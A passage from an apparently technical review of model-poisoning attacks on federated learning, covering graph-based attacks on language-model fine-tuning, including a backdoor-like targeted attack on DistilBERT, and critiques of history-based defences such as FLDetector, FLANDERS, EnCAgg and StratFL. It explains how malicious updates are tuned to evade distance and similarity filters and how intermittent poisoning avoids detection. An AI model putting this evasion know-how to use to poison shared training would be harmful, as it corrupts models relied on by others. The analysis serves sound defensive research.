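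The evidence for stealth is a set of plots showing how far each device's model is from the global model. Under the graph-based attack, the malicious device's model is closer to the global model than the honest devices' models are on all three datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that this makes the attacker difficult to identify.

That follows only if the server looks for models that are too far away. A two-sided test might also flag the attacker for being too close. One low distance would be weak evidence, since one of the five devices is always the closest. But if each device were equally likely to be closest in any round, the chance of a particular one being closest ten times in a row would be about one in ten million. An honest client with unusually typical data could also be closest repeatedly, so the server would still need to know how much honest clients' distances vary.

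Li and colleagues describe a server that discards models beyond a distance threshold, and they say they report the attack's detection rate. However, they present the distances without true or false positive rates, or a run in which the server filtered anything. They mention Krum as a typical defence but did not test it. Because Krum selects models that lie close to many others, it might even have helped the attacker, as it did in the experiments of Baruch and colleagues.

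The comparison attack, which sends models from a fake device, was easier to spot on MNIST than the graph-based attack. The axis of its plot runs to 35, while the axis for the graph-based attack ends at 0.008. On CIFAR-10 the difference largely disappears, with axes that end at 0.02 for the comparison attack and 0.03 for the graph-based attack. An attack using an ordinary variational autoencoder, which ignores the graph, also produced a malicious model much further from the global model than the honest models were.

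The distances on MNIST may be too small to explain the loss of accuracy. If the five clients had equal weight, a malicious model at a distance of less than 0.008 could move the global model by less than 0.002 in a round, or less than 0.2 over all 100 rounds if every move were in the same direction. Whether that is enough to lower accuracy by 20 or 30 points depends on the size of the model's parameters, which the paper doesn't give. The attacker could also increase its weight by claiming to have more data than the other clients.

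The accuracy curves did not decline smoothly. Li and colleagues write that accuracy on MNIST "gradually decreases and fluctuates dramatically". They did not test any accuracy alarm. A fall from 92% to 59% over 100 rounds averages 0.33 points per round. If the global model's accuracy declined steadily at that rate from a known level, the fixed-baseline CUSUM described earlier would, ignoring noise, raise an alarm in round 7, after a loss of about 2.3 points.

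### The convergence theorem

The paper also contains a theorem about training under attack, which its abstract presents as rigorous proof of convergence "with a considerably large optimality gap". This sounds like a proof of damage. In simplified form, the theorem states that after $t$ rounds

$$F(w_g^a(t)) - F^\star \leq \zeta^t\,\Theta + (1-\zeta^t)\,\alpha F^{\max}$$

with

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{\rho\eta}{(1-\alpha)^2}$$

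where:

- $F^\star$ is the lowest possible loss and $\Theta$ the excess loss at the start
- $\alpha$ is the attacker's share of the data that clients claim to have, and so its weight in the average
- $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\rho$ describes how steep the loss is away from its minimum
- $F^{\max}$ is the largest loss the malicious model can have.

The expression on the right is an upper bound on the excess loss. An attack that did no harm would also satisfy this bound, so proving damage requires a lower bound, such as the one by Karimireddy and colleagues.

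The stated limit doesn't match the formula either. For $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, $\zeta^t$ vanishes as training continues, which leaves $\alpha F^{\max}$. Li and colleagues instead give a limit that in the same notation is

$$\frac{2\alpha L_c d_T}{1-\alpha}$$

where $L_c$ limits how quickly the loss can change as the parameters change. If the attacker claims a fifth of the data, the first expression is $0.2\,F^{\max}$ and the second is $0.5\,L_c d_T$. They also behave differently. As the distance limit $d_T$ shrinks to zero, so does the second expression. The first need not, because $F^{\max}$ is a total loss and even a harmless model usually has some. The second expression is $L_c$ times a term from an intermediate step of the proof, so it may be left over from another version of the argument.

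The proof itself has a more serious problem. Li and colleagues argue that training lowers the loss in each round by at least $\eta/2$ times the squared length of the gradient under attack, and they derive an upper limit on that length. Then, in the step from inequality (34a) to (34b), they replace the length with its upper limit, as if the gradient were always at least that long.

Suppose the gradient has length 1, its upper limit is 3 and $\eta = 0.1$. The guaranteed improvement is then 0.05, but the proof uses 0.45. The inequality is reversed, so the bound doesn't follow.

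One symptom of this error is that, in the theorem's formula, the initial excess loss shrinks faster when the attacker claims more of the data. With $\rho\eta = 0.1$, the factor $\zeta$ shrinks this loss by 10% per round if there is no attacker, by 16% if the attacker claims a fifth of the data, and by 40% if it claims half.

The proof also states Jensen's inequality backwards, claiming that the average of squares is at most the square of the average. For the numbers 0 and 2, the average of squares is 2 and the square of the average is 1. The proof then uses convexity to justify $F(a+b) \leq F(a) + F(b)$, which fails even for $F(x) = x^2$ with $a = b = 1$. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, but the support vector machines in the experiments use a loss with a kink. The same steps appear in the 2023 preprint by Li and colleagues and in the later journal version. The accuracy results don't depend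 on the theorem, but the theorem doesn't support them either.

### A variational successor

*Leverage Variational Graph Representation For Model Poisoning on Federated Learning* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the autoencoder with a variational one, which learns a range of plausible graphs instead of a single compressed version. Each point in the graph is a model parameter, and the attacker also chooses which of the overheard models to learn from.

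The experiments again used support vector machines on the same three datasets for 100 rounds, now with 5 to 30 honest devices and one to five attackers. According to the abstract, there was a "gradual drop" in accuracy and existing defences were ineffective. The experiments still measure detection by Euclidean distance, so the objection about models that are too close also applies here. The attack can work with a single overheard model, but less effectively.

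### Language models in 2025

Federated learning of a language model usually starts from a pretrained model, which clients then fine-tune, or train a little further, on their own text. To save computing and bandwidth, they often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Clients and the server exchange only the added parameters.

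In *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models*, Cai, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied the graph method to DistilBERT, a small language model. Six clients, two of them malicious, trained it for 20 rounds to sort articles from the AG News dataset into world, sports, business and science. The malicious clients tried to make the model label business articles containing words such as "stock" or "profit" as sports.

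The paper describes the attack as one that "gradually reduces the accuracy" of such systems, but overall accuracy stayed at about 83%. The misclassification rate for targeted articles jumped from below 2% to 60%. The attack is closer to a backdoor than to an untargeted attack, because the damage is limited to inputs the attacker chose.

An operator could probably have noticed the attack by tracking accuracy separately for each category. Suppose the four categories are equally large and three in ten business articles contain the chosen words. Misclassifying 60% of those articles would lower accuracy on business articles by up to 18 points, but overall accuracy by at most 4.5 points.

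This time the simulated server ran a defence. It flagged updates whose cosine similarity fell below a threshold that adapted to each round's updates, and the malicious clients' updates stayed above it throughout. This is better evidence of update stealth than a plot alone, though the server didn't check for updates that were too similar.

An untargeted version followed in November 2025, in *Graph Representation-Based Model Poisoning on the Heterogeneous Internet of Agents* by Cai, Dong and colleagues. They trained DistilBERT and a larger model, Pythia, on AG News for 50 rounds with seven clients, two of them malicious. They compared their attack with "A Little Is Enough" and with random updates drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the honest clients' updates.

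| Attack | DistilBERT accuracy | Pythia accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 92.0% (level reached) | 89.37% (average) |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 89.45% (average) | 86.84% (average) |
| Random updates | 89.39% (average) | 86.26% (average) |
| Graph-based attack | 81.69% (average) | Between 25% and 70% after a sharp drop |

Pythia's accuracy fell sharply and then swung between 70% and 25%, the level expected from guessing among four categories. The malicious updates may have looked ordinary, but their effect on accuracy was easy to see. The two older attacks lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 to 3 points and would have been much easier to overlook.

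### AugMP and its effect on accuracy

*Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* introduced AugMP, the latest attack in this line, in May 2026. Five honest and two malicious clients trained for 50 rounds on non-IID data. The experiments added a third model, Qwen2.5 with about 500 million parameters, and a second dataset, Yahoo! Answers, with ten categories.

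| Model | Loss in global accuracy, AG News | Loss in global accuracy, Yahoo! Answers | Loss in honest clients' accuracy, AG News | Loss in honest clients' accuracy, Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10% | 8.1% | 12% | 7.2% |
| Pythia | 26% | 13% | 22% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5.8% | 11% | 9% | 5.1% |

These figures are approximate. "A Little Is Enough" and the random attack did less damage throughout, and even less on larger models such as Qwen2.5.

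The paper also lists accuracies on Yahoo! Answers that imply somewhat different losses from those in its text. DistilBERT falls from 70.89% to 63.27%, a loss of 7.6 points (8.1 in the text). Pythia falls from 64.04% to 49.08%, a loss of 15.0 points (13 in the text), and Qwen2.5 from 68.33% to 53.94%, a loss of 14.4 points (11 in the text). Converting these to relative losses doesn't remove the discrepancy. The two sets of figures might come from different rounds or ways of averaging, but the paper doesn't explain why they differ.

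The attacked and attack-free runs may also differ in their number of honest clients. The listed settings are five to seven honest clients and zero to two malicious ones, which suggests that the attack-free run had seven honest clients. If so, part of the measured accuracy loss comes from losing two clients' honest data. This could matter with non-IID data, and a run with only the five honest clients would show how much.

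An operator who has suitable test data and knows what accuracy to expect could detect these losses. AG News has 7,600 test articles, so at 90% accuracy the standard error is about 0.34 points. The smallest loss, 5.8 points, is about 17 times that.

Honest clients might also notice the drop in accuracy. On Yahoo! Answers, the global Pythia model lost about 13% while the honest clients' own models lost only 3.5%, presumably because local training restored much of the accuracy. A client that tested the model before and after local training could see that each new global model was worse than the local model it had just sent, although non-IID data can cause the same pattern without an attack.

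Individual errors may be harder to recognise. In one example, the poisoned Qwen2.5 labels a business story about petrol prices and Walmart as world news, explaining that Walmart operates globally. In another, it labels a story about the sale of an investment business as science and technology. The explanations are fluent, and a user who saw only one of these errors could take it for an ordinary mistake. The paper doesn't include the clean model's answers to the same stories, so the attack may not have caused these errors.

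### A different standard of stealth

AugMP is designed to match the honest updates in both distance and similarity, since the hypothetical server described earlier limits both. An added penalty pushes the malicious update towards these limits, so it doesn't end up much closer to the global update than necessary.

*Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* reports the following differences from honest updates:

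| Attack | Distance from the global update | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| AugMP | Overlaps with honest updates | Closely matches honest updates |
| "A Little Is Enough" | Much smaller | Much higher throughout |
| Random updates | Much larger | Too low early on, too high later |

The paper concludes that updates from "A Little Is Enough" are easier to detect because they lie too close to the global update. This contradicts the 2024 study, also co-authored by Kai Li, which treated an unusually small distance as a sign of stealth. The original graph-autoencoder attack would also look suspicious by the newer standard.

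The result also limits what "A Little Is Enough" shows about stealth. Its updates got past rules that look for distant outliers, but a server that also looked for excessive closeness could probably have found them. How well this would work in practice is still unclear, because the comparison plots distances and similarities but gives no detection or false alarm rates.

Even AugMP's closer match covers only these two measures, compared within each round. Two sets of updates can have the same distances and similarities but change different parameters. The graph covers only 500 or 1,000 selected parameters, about a thousandth of the roughly one million that clients train in the standard setting.

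### Which parts of AugMP matter

To see what each component contributes, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested the weakened attacks on AG News.

Without the added penalty, the malicious updates' distances ranged from 1.0 to 2.8, while honest ones mostly stayed between 1.7 and 2.3. The attack was therefore easier to detect, because malicious updates could fall either below or above the usual honest range. It also did about 7% less damage on DistilBERT and 16% less on Pythia.

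Without the graph component, the attacker built its update from the average honest update. The malicious update's distance was about 60% below the honest values and its cosine similarity about 80% above them, similar to the pattern for "A Little Is Enough". Removing the component also reduced the damage by about 12% on DistilBERT and 20% on Pythia.

The paper doesn't specify whether these reductions are percentage points or shares of the original damage. AugMP lowered DistilBERT's accuracy on AG News by only about ten points, so removing the graph can't have reduced the damage by 12 points unless the attacked model became more accurate than the clean one. If the figures are shares, the graph component accounts for only about 1.2 of the ten points on DistilBERT and 5 of the 26 on Pythia, and would contribute much more to stealth than to damage.

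Another experiment varied how many parameters the clients trained on Yahoo! Answers. Under attack, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 63.3% with the smallest LoRA setting to 52.6% when clients trained the whole model. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 60.2% as the LoRA setting grew, and Pythia's fell to 44.8% before recovering to 53.3%. Accuracy without an attack is available only for the smallest setting. A larger setting might change accuracy even without an attack, so the results don't show which setting is more vulnerable.

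### What the attacker needs to know

All of these attacks rely on overhearing honest clients' updates. The papers argue that this is plausible on wireless networks because anyone in range can receive the signal. But ordinary encryption would prevent other clients from reading the updates.

Li and colleagues accept that encryption helps "to some extent" and cite research on breaking it. One of their examples relies on SSLv2, a long-obsolete protocol that a well-run server would have disabled. Secure aggregation would add another obstacle, because even someone who broke the encryption would find only masked values. It would also stop the server from checking individual updates, so the attacker would have less need to imitate honest ones.

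The attacker also has to wait for the honest clients to send their updates, learn from them, and send its own before the round ends. The experiments give the attacker the current round's updates and don't impose a deadline.

AugMP's attacker also knows the server's limits on distance and similarity. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* justifies this assumption by saying that every participating client knows the limits, but a server has no obvious reason to reveal its detection thresholds. The attack may not require this knowledge. In the November 2025 experiments, Cai and colleagues estimated a distance limit from overheard honest updates and the previous global update, and the malicious updates still followed the honest pattern.

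AugMP's attacker is supposed to work from overheard updates, but the attack's formula maximises the loss on "an independent testing dataset used to evaluate the aggregated global LLM". If the experiments followed the formula, the attacker had labelled examples that a real attacker might lack. The attacker may even have tuned its updates to the same examples the researchers used to measure the damage, which would make the attack look stronger than it would be on new text.

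Finally, the attackers make up a large share of the clients: two of seven (29%) in the AugMP experiments and one in three in the first language-model study. The dilution seen in the 2024 study suggests that the attackers' share matters a good deal. A later section considers how realistic such shares are.

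## Tests of defences that use history

A server that stores updates from earlier rounds could detect a client that repeats the same small bias. Since 2021, researchers have built several defences on this idea, and each has stopped attacks that get past the median or Krum. Most of the tests used attacks that severely damage an undefended model, so it is much less clear how well these defences would work against an attack that causes a slow decline.

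### Averaging one client's updates

In the drift example, each malicious client shifts its reports by one standard deviation, too little to stand out in a single round. If the server averages each client's reports over 25 rounds, and honest noise is independent from round to round, the noise shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{25}$, to 0.2, while the shift stays at 1. The malicious client's average is then five standard deviations of the averaged noise from the honest mean. An honest client would be that far off in the same direction about three times in ten million.

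The server would also still be able to prevent most of the damage, because after 25 rounds the excess loss in the example is about 0.0025, a twentieth of its eventual level.

Non-IID data weaken this test because honest clients then have lasting offsets too. Let $\zeta$ be the standard deviation of these offsets across honest clients, $\sigma$ the noise in one report and $T$ the number of rounds averaged. A constant shift $s$ then stands out by

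$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\zeta^2 + \sigma^2/T}}$$

standard deviations. With $s = \sigma = 1$, this gives:

| Rounds averaged | No lasting offsets | $\zeta = 0.5$ | $\zeta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With $\zeta = 0.5$, no amount of averaging moves the malicious client beyond two standard deviations. Among 1,000 honest clients, about 23 would look at least as suspicious.

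Rare participation is just as serious a problem. If the server picks 1% of clients per round, it needs about 2,500 rounds to collect 25 reports from any given client. In the drift example, most of the damage occurs by round 300. The early reports would also describe a model that has since changed.

### Client momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues leave the averaging to the clients. Each honest client sends a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, instead of its latest gradient:

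$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

Here $g_{i,t}$ is client $i$'s gradient in round $t$, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight on old gradients decays. With $\beta = 0.9$, independent noise shrinks to about 0.23 of its original standard deviation, the same reduction as an equal-weight average over 19 rounds. If a client shifts every report in the same direction by one original standard deviation, the shift eventually reaches about 4.4 standard deviations of the reduced noise.

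A malicious client does not have to follow the formula, but there is less noise to hide its shift. If the ten clients in the drift example reduce their shift to one standard deviation of the momentum, the excess loss settles at about 0.0026 instead of 0.05.

The server still needs a rule that limits outliers. Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping, which starts from a reference point $v$, normally the previous round's result, and limits how far any client can pull away from it:

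$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v \rVert}\right)$$

The clipping radius $\tau$ is the largest distance from $v$ at which an update counts in full. In the ten-client example from the first section, suppose $v = 0.10$ and $\tau = 0.05$. The server treats the bad update of −5.9 as if it were 0.05, and the result is 0.095. If the bad client sends 0.08 instead, clipping changes nothing and the result is 0.098, the same as with plain averaging. Defending against this subtler attack requires momentum.

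Karimireddy and colleagues tested two attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients. Five clients were malicious in the "A Little Is Enough" attack, and 11 were malicious in inner-product manipulation, which sends updates that point against the honest average. Clients trained on small batches of 32 examples, which makes honest gradients noisier and both attacks harder to detect.

Without momentum, every robust rule, including centred clipping, lost significant accuracy to the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Momentum helped nearly all the rules. Under both attacks, momentum combined with centred clipping kept accuracy very close to that of a run without an attack. The paper presents these results as curves, without exact figures.

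The theory points the same way. With IID data and a fixed set of malicious clients, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the malicious share. This shrinks towards zero as training continues, unlike the permanent error in Theorem II. However, the proof for centred clipping covers at most 10% malicious clients, and the experiments had 20% and 44%. The error bound also contains a factor of 4,000, which the paper makes no attempt to reduce. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof that the method works at realistic settings.

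Both parts of the method, momentum and centred clipping, have known limits. Dorfman and colleagues showed that momentum can be harmful when the set of malicious clients changes, and Ruan and colleagues showed that it doesn't remove the lasting error caused by non-IID data. The FMPA attack, which aims for a chosen loss of accuracy, came within one percentage point of its target under centred clipping.

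### FLDetector and consistent attackers

*FLDetector* (2022) tries to identify the malicious clients and remove them. It rests on the observation that a malicious client's updates tend to be inconsistent from one round to the next. The server predicts each client's next update from its last one:

$$\hat{g}_{i,t} = g_{i,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model and $H_t$ is an estimate of how gradients change as the model moves. The server measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates, averages it over several rounds, and flags clients whose average is clearly higher. This requires every client to take part in every round.

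The paper reports that FLDetector accurately detected several attacks on three standard datasets, though detection weakened as the clients' data differed more. Guo and colleagues later found that FLDetector also stopped their "pill" attack, which got past most other defences.

But consistency is a poor test for a client that always pushes the same way. In the drift example, a malicious client reports $\mu x_t - 1 + e_t$, where $e_t$ is that round's noise. If the server knows the slope's rate of change exactly, it predicts

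$$(\mu x_{t-1} - 1 + e_{t-1}) + \mu(x_t - x_{t-1}) = \mu x_t - 1 + e_{t-1}$$

The prediction already contains the shift, so the gap between the report and the prediction is $e_t - e_{t-1}$, the same as for an honest client. Averaging the gap over more rounds doesn't help. This would explain why FLDetector flagged none of the clients in PoisonedFL, the constant-direction attack by Xie and colleagues.

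*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that FLDetector often failed to identify malicious clients during training, and attributed this to non-IID data. It proposes FLForensics, which uses stored checkpoints to identify them afterwards. FLForensics made almost no errors in the study's tests, but it starts from an input that the model has misclassified as the attacker intended, and a slow general loss of accuracy provides no such input.

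### FLANDERS and forecasting

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks via Multidimensional Time Series*, also predict what each client will send. Their filter, FLANDERS, arranges the clients' models in a table $\Theta_t$, with one column per client and one row per parameter, and forecasts the next table from the last:

$$\hat{\Theta}_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

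The matrix $A$ captures relations between parameters, and $B$ captures relations between clients. The server compares each client's model with its forecast, keeps the clients with the smallest gaps, and passes their models to an ordinary aggregation rule. It uses only 500 randomly chosen parameters to limit computation.

The method assumes that honest models are more predictable than malicious ones. To test this, Gabrielli and colleagues compared one honest client with one malicious client over 50 rounds on MNIST. The honest client was more predictable under all four attacks they tried, though the evidence was weakest for the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

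The main tests had 100 clients with non-IID data, all taking part in each of 50 rounds. The table shows the share of malicious updates that each method caught when 20% of clients were malicious. The Min-Max attack creates malicious updates that stray as far as possible while staying within the spread of honest updates. OPT is the attack by Minghong Fang and colleagues described earlier.

| Attack | FLDetector, MNIST | FLDetector, CIFAR-10 | FLANDERS, MNIST | FLANDERS, CIFAR-10 |
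|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 20% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 22% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Min-Max | 19% | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| OPT | 20% | 22% | 13% | 58% |

FLDetector did no better than flagging a random fifth of the clients, which would catch 20% of the malicious ones. The comparison is unfair to FLDetector because Gabrielli and colleagues picked a new random set of malicious clients in every round, while FLDetector averages each client's scores over time, assuming that malicious clients stay malicious. The researchers acknowledge this difference and argue that their setup is more realistic because an attacker can compromise a client at any time.

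The researchers also seem to have helped FLANDERS by setting the number of updates it keeps from the true number of honest clients, although they describe the method as not needing to know that number. In every one of these results, its precision (the share of flagged updates that are malicious) equals the share of malicious updates it caught. The two can be equal only if it flagged exactly as many updates as were malicious, or caught none.

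FLANDERS removes a fixed number of updates, so for every malicious update it misses, it discards an honest one. Under OPT on MNIST, it caught on average 2.6 of the 20 malicious updates, fewer than the four that random removal would have caught, and discarded about 17 honest ones. It missed most of OPT's updates because they were not very unusual. In a smaller test with ten clients, honest models on MNIST had an average gap of 0.54 from their forecasts and OPT's had 0.64, whereas random noise produced a gap of 211.

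None of these attacks resembles a slow decline in accuracy. Under plain averaging, "A Little Is Enough" cut accuracy on MNIST to 12%, which any operator would notice. FLANDERS restored accuracy to 83%.

A client that drifts slowly might well get past FLANDERS, because it fits its forecasts to only the previous two rounds and doesn't add up small gaps between forecasts and submitted models over time. FLANDERS replaces flagged models in its stored history, since a client that repeats a poisoned model would otherwise look predictable. An unflagged poisoned model stays in the history and becomes part of the next forecast, much as a decline in accuracy lowers a moving baseline.

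Gabrielli and colleagues also tested an attacker who uses the same forecasting method. The malicious clients replace some of their parameters with the forecast values, which do not work as well as properly trained ones. If the attacker knows which parameters the server checks, the malicious clients score better than honest ones, and the filter does more harm than good:

| Dataset | Plain average | Plain average with FLANDERS |
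|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78% | 65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 68% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 10% |

These accuracies are from tests with 20 clients, five of them malicious. Gabrielli and colleagues call this attacker's knowledge unrealistic. When the attacker had to guess which parameters mattered, FLANDERS lowered accuracy under plain averaging by only one or two points and raised or maintained it under Multi-Krum. Still, the server checks only for updates far from the forecast, and a two-sided test might also have caught clients whose updates matched the forecast too closely.

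### Poisoning that changes from round to round

An attacker can also evade a defence that tracks each client's record by behaving honestly in most rounds. Suppose the malicious clients in the drift example shift their reports in only one round out of five. Their average shift is then 0.2, so after 25 rounds they stand out by about one standard deviation instead of five, and reaching five takes about 625 rounds. But the attack also does less damage, as the drift is a fifth as large and the excess loss settles at 0.002, a twenty-fifth of what the constant attack causes.

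Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) respond in *EnCAgg* by keeping no record of individual clients, so a client can't build trust in rounds when it doesn't attack and then exploit that trust later. Instead, the server must know at least two clients that are certainly honest.

In every round, the server reduces each update to two numbers by principal component analysis and groups updates that lie close together. It sets the threshold for closeness from the distance between two of the known honest clients. The server keeps the group that contains those two clients, or the nearest group if they are outliers. A small neural network then generates artificial points around the edge of the group, so that honest outliers can join it when the server repeats the grouping. Finally, the server averages the real updates in the group.

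The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients under the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Malicious clients decided separately in each round whether to attack, so the percentages are upper limits. FLGuardian is an earlier defence that groups updates layer by layer.

| Defence | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.03% | 37.07% | 16.84% |
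| Median | 62.13% | 31.89% | 16.46% |
| Krum | 73.46% | 73.25% | 17.16% |
| FLTrust | 80.56% | 56.48% | 20.19% |
| FLGuardian | 81.40% | 80.38% | 16.56% |
| EnCAgg | 81.57% | 81.01% | 80.69% |

EnCAgg's advantage is large when most clients may be malicious, but FLGuardian does almost as well when 10% are. The attack also seems cruder than the original by Baruch and colleagues, who chose the shift to stay within the spread of honest updates. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack as pushing against the average of honest updates, and two clients out of 20 were enough to cut accuracy by 45 points under plain averaging.

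A more careful attacker can exploit EnCAgg's reduction of updates to two numbers. Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker that knows the whole method, keeps its updates close to honest ones in those two dimensions, and deviates in the others. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.51% with 10% malicious clients and 94.67% with 60%. The dataset isn't named, but such high accuracy is consistent with MNIST, where EnCAgg reached 98.60% without an attack. If it was MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy by about one and four points respectively. With 60% malicious clients, the other defences fell to between 70% and 76%.

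The one-point loss matters more for slow poisoning than the more favourable comparison at 60%. EnCAgg accepts any update that resembles a known honest client's in two dimensions, and because it keeps no history, it can't detect that a client's updates are biased in the same direction every round. Theorem II doesn't apply to it, because a server that knows which clients are honest doesn't treat all client names alike. But in the extreme case, such a server could train on those clients alone.

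### StratFL

*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) addresses intermittent poisoning. It models the problem as a repeated game in which neither the server nor the attacker sees the other's choices. In each round the attacker picks an intensity $a$ between 0 and 1, and its clients send $(1 - 2a)$ times their honest gradient. They behave honestly at $a = 0$, contribute nothing at $a = 0.5$, and send the negative of that gradient at $a = 1$. The attacker tries to raise the model's loss without losing the server's trust.

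The server holds some labelled data of its own. It tests every client's model on this data, compares the loss with that of the previous global model, and averages the comparison over five rounds. It then adjusts each client's weight.

The printed formula for the comparison, equation (11), has the wrong sign. It reads

$$c_{k,t} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\ell_{t-1}(1-\epsilon) - \ell_{k,t}\right)$$

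where $\ell_{t-1}$ is the previous global model's loss, $\ell_{k,t}$ is the loss of client $k$'s model, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The paper treats the five-round average of $c$ as the probability that the client is compromised, yet $c$ is higher when the client's model is better.

Suppose the previous loss was 0.50. An honest client that lowers it to 0.40 gets a score of 0.52, and a malicious one that raises it to 0.70 gets 0.45, so the honest client looks more suspicious. According to the same paper's discussion of results, a stronger attack raises $c$, which requires the opposite sign. The error may be only in the published formula, since a server that trusted the worst clients most would be unlikely to perform as well as StratFL did.

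Even with the sign corrected, small differences in loss change the score only slightly. If one client's loss is 0.03 and another's is 0.04, their scores differ by only about 0.0025.

Twarakavi and Nadendla ran 50 rounds with ten clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The server held 1,000 labelled examples, and the attacker had another 1,000. Clients received random samples of the data, so they were IID. On MNIST:

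| Malicious share | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 40% | All methods at about 99% |
| 50% | Median and trimmed mean fall to 10%; StratFL stays above 99% |
| 70% | StratFL still above 99% |
| 80% | StratFL declines |
| 90% | StratFL at 10% |

StratFL therefore has no real advantage on MNIST until half the clients are malicious, because plain averaging still moves the model in the right direction below that share. If all clients have similar gradients and a share $\alpha$ of them attacks at intensity $a$, the plain average is $1 - 2\alpha a$ times the honest gradient. With 40% malicious clients at full intensity, the factor is 0.2, so training is slower. Training stops at 50% and reverses above that.

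On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell for every method as the malicious share grew, and StratFL did best throughout. Twarakavi and Nadendla report a 10% improvement over existing methods. They also write that FLTrust did better than StratFL at very high malicious shares, but object that FLTrust trains on server-held data, which they consider unreasonable in most deployments. StratFL also needs labelled data on the server, and more than FLTrust used in some of its tests.

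These experiments provide little evidence about poisoning that stops and starts. The attacker began at an intensity of 0.5, adjusted it in small steps and, according to the paper, held it steady once the server's weights had settled. The server was also least accurate at estimating which clients were malicious when only one in ten was, which is the most plausible case in practice.

### Checks on the global model's history

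A server can also keep a record of the global model rather than of the clients. In BaFFLe, proposed by Andreina and colleagues in 2020, a group of clients tests the new global model on their own data in each round. Each client calculates the error rate for every class and compares the latest change in these rates with the changes between earlier accepted models. If enough clients report an abnormal change, the server rejects the round and returns to the previous model.

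Measuring errors separately for each class can reveal damage that overall accuracy hides, such as the mislabelled business articles in the language-model experiment described earlier. But Andreina and colleagues designed and tested BaFFLe for backdoors, and their results don't show how it would respond to a slow loss of general accuracy.

BaFFLe is likely to have difficulty detecting gradual accuracy loss for two reasons. Its baseline moves with each accepted model, so a loss of 0.1 percentage points per round would soon look normal. The clients' tests are also noisy. A client with 200 examples spread evenly over ten classes has 20 per class, so a 10% error rate in one class has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Pooling 50 such clients would reduce this to about 0.95 points, which is still far larger than the loss per round.

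Comparing the new model with one from 50 or 100 rounds earlier, or running a cumulative-sum test with a fixed baseline, would make a slow decline easier to see. None of the studies in this section tested its defence on a model that slowly lost accuracy it had already reached, so the most direct test of a history-based defence against slow poisoning still seems to be missing. The studies report final or best accuracy, or how many malicious updates the defence caught.

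### What the defences cost

| Defence | Extra requirement | Works under secure aggregation? | Effect on honest clients with unusual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum with centred clipping | Clients keep a running average | Only if clients clip their own updates | Less influence |
| FLDetector | All clients take part in every round | No | Possible removal |
| FLANDERS | Clients take part often | No | Possible exclusion from the round |
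| EnCAgg | At least two clients known to be honest | No | Possible exclusion from the round |
| StratFL | Labelled data on the server | No | Less weight |
| BaFFLe | Clients test each new model | Yes | May trigger rejection of a whole round |

False alarms do more harm when the server acts on them permanently. Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent removal of suspected clients "a decision of high risk". They also discuss clearing the list of suspects at regular intervals, but how well this works depends heavily on the interval chosen. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that existing detectors often mistake honest clients for malicious ones in complex settings, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together.

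Reducing a client's influence harms accuracy less than excluding the client. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this on a version of MNIST in which each class was half as common as the one before, with 16 clients and no attacker. The median and similar rules reached only 75% accuracy because they learned the two most common classes and ignored the other eight. An operator could easily mistake the median's low accuracy for a sign of an attack. Centred clipping did not have this limit. EnCAgg also excludes outliers but lost much less accuracy than the median. Without an attack, it was about half a percentage point less accurate than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 points less on MNIST.

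FLANDERS depends on clients participating often. When a client has no recent history, FLANDERS compares the client's model with the global model instead, and Gabrielli and colleagues accept that the method then becomes a heuristic much like Krum. They recommend it for federations of tens or hundreds of organisations, not for millions of phones.

Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation, because one step per round is often enough. Every client knows the reference point and could clip its own momentum before masking it. But the server couldn't check that a client had clipped its momentum unless the client supplied a cryptographic proof.

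## Evidence from running systems and realistic conditions

All the attacks on federated learning described so far took place in simulations, and none of the studies discussed here documents a slow attack on a deployed federated system. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because an operator who blamed a gradual loss of accuracy on ordinary causes would not report an attack. The closest evidence comes from two older kinds of system that also learned from untrusted participants, and from simulations that imitate the conditions of large deployments.

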